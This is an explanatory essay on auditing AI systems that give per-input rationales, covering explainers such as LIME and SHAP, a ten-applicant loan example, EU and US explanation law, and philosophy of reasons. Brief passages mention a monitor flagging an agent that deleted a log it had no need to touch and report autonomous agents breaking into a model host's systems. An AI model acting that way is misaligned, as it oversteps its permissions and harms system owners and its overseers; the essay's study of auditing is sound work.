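# Auditing AI systems that give a different rationale for every input

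## What does it mean for a system to give a different rationale for every input?

An instance-specific explanation, or rationale, is the reason offered for one output of an AI system on one input. It may be the two facts that counted most against a loan applicant, an earlier patient with a similar scan, or a paragraph that a chatbot writes beneath its answer. Such rationales matter most when a model is too complex for anyone to understand as a whole. An auditor, someone who checks the system from outside, then has many separate reasons but no common rule to check them against.

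Older decision systems came with the rule they used to decide. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) defines one such system, the scorecard, as a linear model that assigns points to features. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) traces the format back at least to criminal justice work in the 1920s and includes a scorecard for sleep apnea that gives 4 points for age 60 or over and 4 for hypertension. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) describes one for credit-card default that gives 5 points for heavy use of available credit, 3 for a short time in employment and 1 for low age, and flags any application with 6 points or more. An applicant who meets only the first two conditions scores 8, so the card flags the application.

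Without any data, a reader can also work out which applicants the card flags. Neither 5 points alone nor 3 plus 1 reaches the threshold, so the card flags exactly those applicants who use much of their credit and meet at least one of the other two conditions. That rule applies to every past and future applicant. It is a global rule, meaning one fixed description, readable by a person, that covers all of a system's outputs.

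Lenders have reasons to give up the fixed values of a traditional scorecard. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) explain in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that such a scorecard assigns the same value to 85% utilization (the share of a credit limit in use) whether the applicant has paid every bill on time for fifteen years or opened a first account two years ago and has lately fallen behind. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, can let the effect of utilization depend on the rest of the record. That may well be closer to how people come to default, but it means that no table lists a single value for 85% utilization.

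### A fixed function without a readable rule

A system that gives a different rationale for every input still follows a rule. Once training stops, a neural network or a set of boosted trees is a fixed function, so the same input yields the same output. (Language models usually add random sampling, but this is true of them too once the operator fixes the random seed.) *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) describes such a system as a pair of functions, a predictor f that maps each input x to an output f(x) and an explainer e that maps the same input to an explanation e(x). The predictor can stay fixed while e(x) differs for every x, but the auditor has no description of f short enough to read.

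How short a rationale needs to be depends on the reader. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that a person can take in a small decision tree whole but can understand a large tree of modest depth only one path at a time, with each path serving as the rationale for the inputs that follow it. Lumadjeng and colleagues start from a loan-default model that is a single equation over forty-two features, which is fully visible but which hardly anyone could use. They cut it to a rule over seven features, which leaves out the other thirty-five and the size of every effect.

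### Where the rationales come from

The most familiar source of per-input rationales is an explainer run on a finished model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many random variations of one input by removing parts of it and queries the model on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the answers, giving more weight to the variations closest to the original. The output is a short list of features with weights. If a model diagnoses a patient with flu, the list might show sneezing and headache counting toward the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counting against it.

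SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, outputs one number per feature, and the numbers have to add up:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

Here φ₀ is the average prediction, which is the one to make without knowing anything about the applicant. Each other φ is the change in the prediction when one feature is revealed, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed. Suppose the model predicts a 20% risk of default on average and 65% for this applicant. SHAP might then attribute 30 percentage points to the debt ratio, 20 to a short job history and minus 5 to savings.

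Anchors, a method from the inventors of LIME, outputs an if-then rule instead. It adds conditions one at a time until the model gives the same output on at least 95% of the random variations of the input that satisfy the rule, subject to a small chance of sampling error. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) ran it on a model of 400 boosted trees that sorts loans from the Lending Club website into good and bad. One rule was that the model labels a loan bad if the FICO credit score is 649 or less.

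An anchor includes its scope, the set of inputs to which it applies, so anyone can check whether a new applicant's credit score is below 650. LIME and SHAP explanations do not specify their scope. In LIME's explanation of one film review, the word "not" can count toward a positive verdict, while in the next review it does not, and the list of weights does not show where the change happens. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) had to leave SHAP out of their analysis in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* because it is unclear what region of inputs a set of SHAP values describes. Lay users have the same trouble. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a loan-explanation assistant whose instructions explicitly warn that the SHAP chart is about the selected applicant only and does not show which factors matter across applicants.

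Other models choose the features themselves as part of making the prediction. *Learning to Explain* (2018), which presented the method L2X, introduced this as instancewise feature selection, in contrast to the usual practice of choosing one set of features for a whole dataset. A selector picks a few features for each input, and another part of the system predicts from those. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives an example where this makes sense, a cafe whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea above it. L2X has to select the same number of features for every input, while the later methods INVASE and REAL-x can select two on a cold day and three on a warm one. These systems are more similar to the explainers than they look. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits LIME, SHAP,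 L2X and INVASE into one framework, since all of them judge a feature by what happens when it is removed.

A rationale can also consist of similar past cases. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) describes a hypothetical patient who is given an intermediate risk because they resemble one past patient with short survival and another with moderate survival. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) lists related approaches, including nearest neighbours, the training examples that most influenced a prediction, and ProtoPNet, an image classifier that matches parts of a picture to stored parts of training pictures. A match of this kind can look more conclusive than it is. In a worked example from *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025), a network labels a bird a royal penguin,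 and the rationale is its strongest match, a royal penguin's beak with a score of 8. A second bird has the same beak with the same score, but it also matches two emperor penguin features with scores of 6 and 7. The network labels this bird an emperor penguin, even though the royal penguin's beak is still the strongest match.

The last source is prose. A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers or justify the answer afterwards. A monitor, which is a model or program that judges another model's behaviour case by case, often adds a sentence or two to its verdict, for instance that an agent deleted a log file it had no need to touch. Prose is the easiest kind of rationale to read and probably the hardest to compare. Two anchors match if they are the same rule, but two paragraphs can give the same reason in different words, so someone has to decide whether they match before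 counting them.

### Ten loan applicants

A small invented case is enough to show the difficulty. A lender's system decides on ten applications and attaches a rationale to each. Four of the ten applicants have a debt ratio (monthly debt payments as a share of income) above 40%:

| Applicant | Debt ratio | Decision | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | above 40% | decline | "because the debt ratio is above 40%" |
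| B | above 40% | decline | "because the debt ratio is above 40%" |
| C | above 40% | decline | "because of a short job history" |
| D | above 40% | approve | "because of ten years in one job" |

The other six have ratios of 40% or less.

Each rationale is sensible by itself, but A might question the decision after hearing about D. There may be nothing wrong, since D has ten years in one job, A may not, and a single unchanging rule could produce both decisions. This kind of variation comes from differences between the inputs and occurs even with a scorecard. The credit card scorecard, for example, flags one applicant for heavy credit use and short employment, and another for heavy credit use and youth.

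Rationales may also differ because the explainer is random, which is a fault. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, trained a model of 500 decision trees on breast cancer data and ran LIME on one test case 100 times, asking for the top five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and even those changed order from run to run. The model and the case stayed the same, so the differences came from LIME's random variations. *Green LIME* (2025) describes this instability as the most frequent criticism of LIME and notes that fixing the random seed makes the runs agree. A different seed could still have produced a different list, so this fix partly just hides the instability. Zhou and colleagues instead keep adding variations until a statistical test indicates that a repeat run would select the same features.

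The other fault is a shifting standard. If the lender relaxed its limit or replaced the model between B's application and D's, then A and D faced different rules, and comparing their files won't show why their outcomes differed. The standard used to explain a decision can also shift. Sudjianto and Burakov simulate an applicant with a recent serious delinquency and a utilization of 53%. Compared with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed, the main reason for the low score is delinquency. Compared with passing applicants who have more similar delinquency histories and an average utilization of 27%, the main reason is revolving credit, even though the applicant's record and the model haven't changed. Either comparison is defensible, but if a lender switched between them from one applicant to the next, the reasons it gave different applicants would not be comparable.

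Mixing explanation methods would cause similar problems. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They conclude that every method in this family relies on assumptions.

An auditor who can submit files can roughly tell these causes apart by resubmitting A's application. If the decision stays the same but the rationale changes, the explainer is random or someone has altered its settings. If the decision changes, the standard has changed or the system's outputs are partly random. If neither changes, the auditor can start to examine what distinguishes A from D.

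### What an auditor tries to do, and with what access

Overseeing such a lender involves three tasks. The first is comparing rationales, which means checking whether the ground for one decision is compatible with the ground for another, as with A and D. Two measures, consistency and sufficiency, quantify this. The second is combining rationales into an account of the whole system. "Decline above 40% unless the applicant has ten years in one job" would fit all four decisions if A and B have shorter records, but their rationales leave that out. LIME's inventors hoped that a few well-chosen explanations could give a picture of a whole model, but warned that an explanation can be faithful near one input and wrong about the model at large. The third is certifying, which means giving a stated guarantee about decisions that nobody has looked at yet. No certificate could guarantee that every applicant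 who fits A's rationale will get A's decision, because D fits it and got a different one.

How far an auditor gets with any of these depends on which of four levels of access the auditor has. With outputs only, the auditor of the ten loans has the applications and the decisions, and can see that one in four high-debt applicants was approved. With outputs and explanations, the auditor also has the explanations in the last column of the table. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg analyse this level because they think it is the most realistic one where companies disclose as little as possible. In their setting, the auditor receives a random sample of inputs, outputs and explanations, and cannot choose the inputs. With chosen queries, the auditor can resubmit D's file with three years in the job instead of ten and see whether it is still approved. With the full model, the auditor can inspect the weights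 and follow the computation.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the system's inner workings, white-box access gives a full view, including the weights, and "outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits should have at least black-box access. An auditor who has only a sample of decisions and explanations falls below that minimum, because they cannot choose the inputs.

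Access to a model's internals helps with some audit tasks more than others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their access, from the model's output alone to its hidden layers, along with the number of queries and the size of the auditing network. More queries and computing power mattered more than internal access for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups. Internal access was decisive for catching a developer who answers a query with the model's response to some other input. That second task is close to the worry about rationales, since a lender that can substitute answers this way can also substitute the reasons it gives for them.

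*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access to the most advanced systems is often black-box only and remains at the company's discretion. One exception, cited in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), is the evaluation group Apollo Research, which got rate-limited access to the hidden written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. But after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers could not query the main model involved.

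## Does the law require consistent grounds across decisions, or only a reason for each?

For the most part, the law requires only a reason for each decision. Applicant A, whom the lender declined for a debt ratio above 40%, can demand a reason in both the European Union and the United States. Neither jurisdiction gives A a general right to learn why applicant D, who also had a ratio above 40%, got the loan.

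A law can require a decision-maker to give the person affected a reason, to treat like cases alike, or to keep records that a supervisor can inspect. Meeting one of these requirements does little to meet the others. The lender could send every applicant a truthful letter and still decide similar applications differently. It could also keep perfect records that nobody compares.

### The European right to an explanation

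Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Radtke's *Right to explanation* describes this as a general prohibition with exceptions, and notes that in most cases the person can have a human decide again. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, along with its significance and expected consequences.

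In its SCHUFA judgment of 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that an automated score is itself a decision if it plays a determining role in the outcome, according to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024). Article 22 can therefore apply to a credit agency that only calculates a score, even if a bank or phone company makes the final decision.

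That left a dispute about what "the logic involved" means. Articles 13 and 14 use the same words for information that a company must provide beforehand, when there is no decision yet to explain. Some lawyers concluded that a general description of the system would satisfy Article 15 too. Radtke replies that a request for access would then be pointless, because the person would receive only what the company had already published. By the time someone makes a request, the company also knows more about the specific decision.

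The Court settled the matter on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit standing insufficient, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Yet *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by withholding meaningful information about the logic, or at least by not properly explaining why it could not provide that information. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the Court what the company had to do in practice.

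The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have changed the result. For instance, a lender could tell a rejected applicant that a debt ratio of 38% would have led to approval. Lawyers and computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. It also implies that anyone else with a ratio of 38% and an otherwise identical file should get the loan.

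LIME, one of the explainers that lenders use, can pick different features each time it runs on the same file, so a company would struggle to defend such a list as the principles it "actually" applied.

The company does not have to hand over its algorithm. The Court held that an algorithm alone is not a concise and intelligible explanation, and Radtke reads the judgment to mean that disclosing it is neither necessary nor sufficient. If the company believes that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically exclude access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

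This procedure could bring other applicants' files into the dispute, though only the authority or court is sure to see them. Otherwise the judgment is about one person's data and result. It does not require Dun & Bradstreet to show that it would have scored a similar customer the same way.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a second right to an explanation. The text of the provision, which appears on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, has several conditions:

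| Part of Article 86 | What it means for a loan applicant |
|---|---|
| Any affected person can ask | A can ask for an explanation |
| The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must answer | The lender must answer, even if another company built the model |
| The deployer took the decision on the basis of the system's output | A decision by a loan officer who relied on a score can count |
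| The system is a high-risk one in Annex III, outside point 2 (critical infrastructure) | Annex III includes the scoring of individuals' credit |
| The decision has legal or similarly significant effects, which the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | A must consider the refusal harmful in one of these ways, for example as discrimination |
| The person gets an explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken" | The lender describes what the score contributed and what mattered most |
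| Paragraph 2: other EU or national law can make exceptions | Some applicants may have no right to an answer |
| Paragraph 3: the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it | If a machine decided alone, A normally has to use the GDPR |

Article 6(3) of the Act contains a further exception. A system in one of the Annex III areas does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for someone else's assessment. AlgoSoc warns that operators may use this exception to exempt their own systems from the law, and so from the duty to explain.

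Lawyers disagree about how much Article 86 adds. Radtke sees little difference in scope between it and the GDPR, since nearly every decision about a particular person involves personal data. He thinks Article 86 matters mainly for explaining the AI system's role, including how several systems interacted, which could help someone bring a product liability claim. AlgoSoc thinks it adds more. When a public body uses an algorithm to select people for a fraud investigation and officials then investigate them, the decision is usually not automated enough for Article 22 of the GDPR, but Article 86 can cover it. AlgoSoc's view seems better, because Radtke's point about personal data does not address Article 22's requirement that the decision be made by a machine alone.

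Article 86 refers to "the decision taken", in the singular. It entitles a person to a reason for that decision but does not require the deployer to compare it with decisions about anyone else.

### Has Article 86 applied since August 2026?

The official text supports applying the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act from 2 August 2026, but a lender would have good arguments against owing an explanation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act's timetable in July 2026. The general starting date is still 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions. One exception delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and most duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and no listed exception covers it.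 Under the amended *Article 113*, which sets the dates, the right to an explanation therefore takes effect more than a year before the main rules on high-risk systems.

Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III. A lender could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, so anyone can check whether it lists credit scoring. The reasons for the delay also favour the applicant, because the European Union cited late technical standards and late appointments of national authorities, and a lender needs neither to explain a refusal.

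The amended Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. It applies "this Regulation" to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the Chapter III date only if those systems undergo significant design changes from that date on. The Act's definition of an operator includes deployers, so a literal reading exempts a lender from both Article 86 and the technical duties for any scoring system it already uses. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

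The article does not limit the exemption to product requirements, although one can argue that it was meant only for them, since the recital explaining it is about selling further units without new certification. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act becomes generally applicable and does not mention Article 86. Until a court rules, a refused applicant has a much stronger case under the GDPR.

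### Reasons for credit denials in the United States

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a declined credit applicant to a statement of the specific principal reasons. The lender cannot merely say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach the passing score. The official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It also lets the lender name a factor, such as length of residence, without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

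The commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the principal reasons for a low score. A lender can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of those who just passed, or below the average of all applicants. In the simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, changing the comparison group changed the main reason from delinquency to revolving credit. So two lenders with the same model could lawfully send the same applicant different reasons. Regulation B requires each reason to be specific and true, but does not address whether anyone could compare it with the reasons in other letters.

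The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, published two circulars on how this applies to complex models. In Circular 2022-03, as quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault, it warned that a lender cannot excuse a missing explanation by saying that its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". In Circular 2023-03, it said that a lender using the sample form for denial letters could not tick the nearest reason if the real reason was something else.

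The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The circulars had only interpreted Regulation B, which still requires specific reasons, so a lender with an opaque model still owes the applicant the true principal reasons. But the CFPB is now less likely to act on a vague letter. It announced in the Federal Register (2025) that it was reducing enforcement to what statutes require and would not prioritise action against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance.

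Colorado is about to go further than federal law in one respect. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 banks there will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. They will also have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. That would help an applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payment, but it would not help A find out about D.

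### Where the law requires like treatment

Private lenders have no general duty to treat similar applicants alike. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids them to discriminate against applicants because of sex, race, age and certain other characteristics. A lender that flipped a coin to choose between two applicants with identical files would not be discriminating on any of those grounds.

Until recently, federal regulators also looked for disparate impact, where a neutral policy produces worse results for a protected group. This part of credit law relied most on comparing large numbers of decisions. The CFPB has removed it from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026), the agency will no longer use this kind of statistical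 analysis under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's interpretation (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026).

The change could make individual rationales more important as evidence. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Final Rule Reshapes Fair Lending Enforcement Under ECOA* (2026) expects legal risk to shift from statistical outcomes toward how lenders make and document their decisions. If a lender rejected women for a high debt ratio but approved men with the same ratio, each rejection letter might be accurate. Someone would have to compare the letters with the men's files to find evidence of intentional discrimination, which remains illegal.

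Public authorities have to pay more attention to their own past decisions. The EU's trade mark office, for example, must take into account its decisions on similar applications and consider "with especial care" whether to decide the same way again, but it need not reach the same result. Diaz Abad (2023), in *Case law of the CJEU on the Rule of Law*, traces the duty to consider past decisions to the principles of equal treatment and sound administration, which the Court of Justice applied to the office in the *Technopol* judgment of 2011. The office must also respect the principle of legality, so an applicant cannot demand that it repeat an earlier mistake. Researchers in AI and law have built formal models of stricter duties, under which past cases are binding.

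In the United States, an agency may change its position if it explains the change. The leading case is *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, had tolerated isolated swear words on air and then began to treat them as indecent. The Supreme Court let the new policy stand. It held that an agency must show that it knows it is changing course and give good reasons for the new policy, but need not prove that they are better than the reasons for the old one. The agency must explain more fully if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have come to rely on the old policy.

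The CFPB gave such an explanation when it withdrew its circulars. In its Federal Register notice, the agency writes "Our policy has changed" and says it now wants to issue guidance only where that is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. It also argues that nobody had good grounds to rely on the old documents, since guidance generally does not bind anyone, and adds that the withdrawals are "not necessarily final". These reasons apply to a long list of documents on subjects as different as medical debt and overdraft fees, so a reader learns little about what the agency thought was wrong with the circulars on algorithms.

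If the lender were a federal agency, it would have to acknowledge and defend relaxing its debt limit between B's application and D's. A private lender can change its model between the two applications without telling B, and its letters to B and D would each be correct under the standard in force at the time of the decision.

### Records for a supervisor

Regulation B requires lenders to keep consumers' applications, the information they used to evaluate each one and the statements of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. An examiner can in principle use these records to group refusals by stated reason and check whether applicants with the same problem got the same result.

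The AI Act will require high-risk systems to have technical documentation and to log events automatically. Companies will have to keep the logs for at least six months. The EU postponed these duties to December 2027. The logging rule does not require a recorded reason for each output, so an auditor could find every score that a system calculated but no explanation for any of them.

Supervisors have stronger powers to demand explanations than individuals do. Under Article 75a, which the European Union added to the AI Act in July 2026, the AI Office can order companies to give it access to their AI systems and to explain them. It can also inspect their premises, make them retain data and appoint outside auditors. A refused applicant, by contrast, sees one output and one explanation. But the AI Office's powers cover only a limited group of systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose model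 by the same company or group that developed the model, and those in very large online platforms and search engines. National financial supervisors generally remain responsible for banks' credit models.

Under the amended Article 77, bodies that enforce equality law can also request documentation they need for their work, through the authority that supervises the AI system. None of these provisions requires anyone to check whether the reasons given in one case are consistent with those given in another.

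### The Apple Card investigation

New York's inquiry into the Apple Card is one of the few published examples of a regulator examining automated credit decisions on a large scale. Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the card in August 2019, and Goldman Sachs made the credit decisions. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Customer service could not explain the difference to him. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar difference.

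The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes two checks. For the first, the Department examined underwriting data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch until the first complaints. It used regression analysis to estimate whether women got different results from men after allowing for differences in their credit records. It found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no violation of fair lending law.

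For its second check, the Department asked the bank to explain its decisions about the people who had complained of discrimination. The bank could identify the factors behind each decision, including credit scores, debt, income and missed payments. The Department concluded that the decisions appeared to follow the bank's credit policy and that none of the factors was unlawful. Many complainants had assumed that spouses who share finances should get equal terms, but often one spouse had a mortgage or several credit cards in their own name while the other had a single card.

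The investigation examined outcomes in bulk, but it examined individual reasons only for people who complained. Those people were an unusual sample, since almost all had expected a better result because of past success with credit. The Department could also check the reasons against the bank's credit policy, which would help less with a model whose behaviour no written policy fully describes. The report does not list the variables in the regression or say how many complaints the Department examined, so an outsider can't repeat either check.

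Even a perfect regression of this kind could miss inconsistent decisions. Suppose two women and two men have identical files, and the bank approves one woman and one man. Half of each group gets a card, so the regression would show no difference between the sexes, even though the bank treated identical files differently. To notice this, the Department would have had to match similar applicants, compare their results, and ask the bank for its reasons in the pairs that differed.

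Within days of the original complaints, the bank reviewed the two couples' files again and raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. The report does not mention any change in the women's finances. It seems the same files could support two very different limits, depending on whether anyone had complained in public.

The bank also had no legal duty to explain most of these results to customers. As the New York State Department of Financial Services notes, lenders must give reasons when they deny credit but not when they grant it on worse terms. The entrepreneur's wife had a card, so the law did not entitle her to a reason for the low limit.

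### Can an individual explanation help someone challenge a decision?

Some lawyers doubt that explanations to individuals achieve much. *Dun & Bradstreet*, an article on the Austrian case, calls the judgment a "pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest AI decisions. It accepts that the Court strengthened their position by requiring explanations they can understand. But the Court also ruled out in-depth technical disclosure and introduced a burdensome procedure for weighing trade secrets. Both make it harder for a person to assess a system independently of the company that runs it.

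The loan example supports this criticism. If the lender tells A that a ratio of 38% would have led to approval, A can work on the ratio but can't tell whether the lender applies the same limit to others. A probably wouldn't know that D exists. The company chooses the explanation, and the person who receives it has no other case to test it on.

AlgoSoc defends the right by arguing that a person can get the information directly from the decision-maker, without starting legal proceedings, and then decide whether to go to court. Radtke adds that a company could explain its system by giving the person limited access to the decision-making tool. This would be a much bigger concession than a letter. A could enter the same file, changed only to show ten years in one job, which is the fact the lender cited for D, and see whether the answer changes. But the Court did not order this, and a company worried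 about its trade secrets would be unlikely to offer it.

The Austrian case is perhaps the best argument for individual explanations. A customer with a good score was refused, so something had gone wrong with either the score or the way someone used it, and she needed an explanation of her own case to find out which. Such errors are common enough to matter. The New York report cites a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study in which 5% of consumers had errors in their credit reports serious enough to raise their cost of borrowing. Those people know their own finances better than any auditor does, and they can use a specific reason to find the error.

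The critics are right about inconsistency between applicants, though, because an applicant cannot discover it from their own file. A supervisor with both applicants' files could, but neither the GDPR nor Regulation B requires a supervisor to compare them.

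## When do two rationales agree, and when do they conflict?

A supervisor with both files can compare the rationales for A and D. The lender declined A "because the debt ratio is above 40%" and approved D, whose ratio was also above 40%, "because of ten years in one job". If the first rationale covers everyone with a ratio above 40%, the lender broke it by approving D, but if it is only about A, nothing in D's file can conflict with it.

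### What a reason commits someone to

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in a 1995 article, and again in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, that a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. Someone who carries an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that they would carry one on other days with that forecast. Someone who gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children can expect a friend to ask for a donation to another charity that does the same. They can refuse, perhaps because they have run out of money or the charities differ in some other way, but they owe the friend an answer.

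The commitment is therefore presumptive, meaning that other reasons can defeat it. A's letter creates a presumption that the lender will also decline D, but ten years in one job may be enough to rebut it. The conflict would be much clearer if the lender had approved someone with a ratio above 40% who was otherwise like A.

Schauer's example of a court failing to honour such a commitment is *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948). The US Supreme Court refused to let state courts enforce agreements that barred people from buying homes because of their race. Its reason was that private discrimination becomes an act of the state when the state's courts enforce it. The Court was later unwilling to apply that reason to every racially restrictive will, or to every landowner who used trespass law out of racism. Lawyers call a decision "unprincipled" when the court won't follow its own reason in later cases.

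Schauer also explains that courts often prefer narrow reasons because a broad reason ties them to results in future cases whose facts they cannot foresee. A lender has the same incentive. If it told A that it refused because of a ratio above 40% combined with two years in the current job and no savings, it would commit itself to far less than with a broader reason, and an auditor would find it harder to catch the lender in a contradiction.

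The philosopher R. M. Hare made a similar claim about moral judgments, which he called universalizability. According to LeMasters's *Hare on Universalizability*, Hare held that a moral judgment commits the speaker to making the same judgment about anything exactly like the first case, or like it in the relevant respects. In Hare's main example, a creditor wants to send his debtor to prison but also owes money to someone else. If he says that he ought to imprison his debtor, he has to accept that his own creditor ought to imprison him. He can point to a difference between the two cases, but only one that he would still consider relevant if the roles were reversed.

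By this test, the lender could not defend D's approval by saying that D is the manager's cousin, unless it was willing to favour everyone's cousins. Ten years in one job is a better defence, since any applicant could have it. This exception makes the lender's rule longer, but that is not a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* credits Hare with separating universality from generality, which philosophers had confused. A principle is universal if it refers to no particular individual, and general if it covers a wide class of cases. "Decline anyone above 40% unless they have ten years in one job" is less general than "decline anyone above 40%", but just as universal.

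The philosopher Don Locke objected that Hare's requirement is trivial, because it amounts to saying that cases are alike unless they are different. This is a serious problem when applying the requirement to a computer system. A trained model without randomness always gives identical files identical decisions, and two real files almost always differ in some way. Whether a model meets the requirement therefore depends on which differences are relevant. The model contains no list of relevant differences, so the auditor has to supply one, for example by ruling out the hour at which someone applied.

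### Can the same fact count the other way?

Moral particularists deny that a reason must work the same way everywhere. Jonathan Dancy's *Moral Particularism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example from perception. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who knows they have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. The red appearance is then no longer a reason to believe the thing is red, not even one outweighed by stronger reasons. Dancy thinks moral reasons can vary in the same way.

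In lending, the same fact can count against one applicant and in favour of another. A high debt ratio counts against someone who wants to borrow for a holiday, but it may count in favour of someone who wants to replace several expensive debts with a cheaper one, because the new loan would lower their monthly payments. Gradient-boosted trees can learn this kind of dependence, so an auditor who finds that a high ratio hurt one applicant and helped another has not yet found a fault.

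Dancy also distinguishes a reason from a condition that enables it. A promise to do something is a reason to do it. The fact that nobody forced the promise is not a further reason, but a forced promise might not count. A long job record could similarly affect whether D's debt ratio counts as a reason. Perhaps the ratio counted against D and the job record outweighed it, or perhaps, with ten years in one job, the ratio did not count at all.

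An auditor who can submit files could tell whether D's job record outweighed the high ratio or stopped it from counting. Suppose a high ratio subtracts 5 points, ten years in one job adds 6, a missed payment subtracts 2, and the lender approves anyone with a total of at least zero. D has 1 point and passes. If the auditor adds a missed payment, D falls to −1 and fails, while the same file with a low ratio has 4 points and passes. The ratio still changes the result, so the job record had only outweighed it. If the ratio had not counted, D's file would get the same result with a high or a low ratio, whatever else the auditor added.

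Dancy's opponents, the generalists, reply that the conditions can be built into the reason. A's rationale would become "because the debt ratio is above 40% and the applicant has less than ten years in one job". Dancy answers that such a list can keep growing, and that a finished list would guarantee that it contains a reason but would no longer be a reason itself. That may be a good objection in ethics, but an auditor wants such a guarantee. The practical problem is that a model with hundreds of trees might need a list too long for anyone to read.

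A fixed rule can also produce reasons that vary from case to case. Hooker argues that even if Dancy's distinction between reasons and enabling conditions is sound, it does not entail particularism. The loan example supports this, since one fixed rule with an exception for long job records makes the ratio decisive for A and harmless for D. *Particular Reasons* (Berker, 2007) summarises the particularists' stronger claim that no finite description captures when a fact becomes a reason or how reasons combine. This cannot be true of a trained model, because its weights are a finite description of both. But that description doesn't help a reader who can't make sense of millions of weights.

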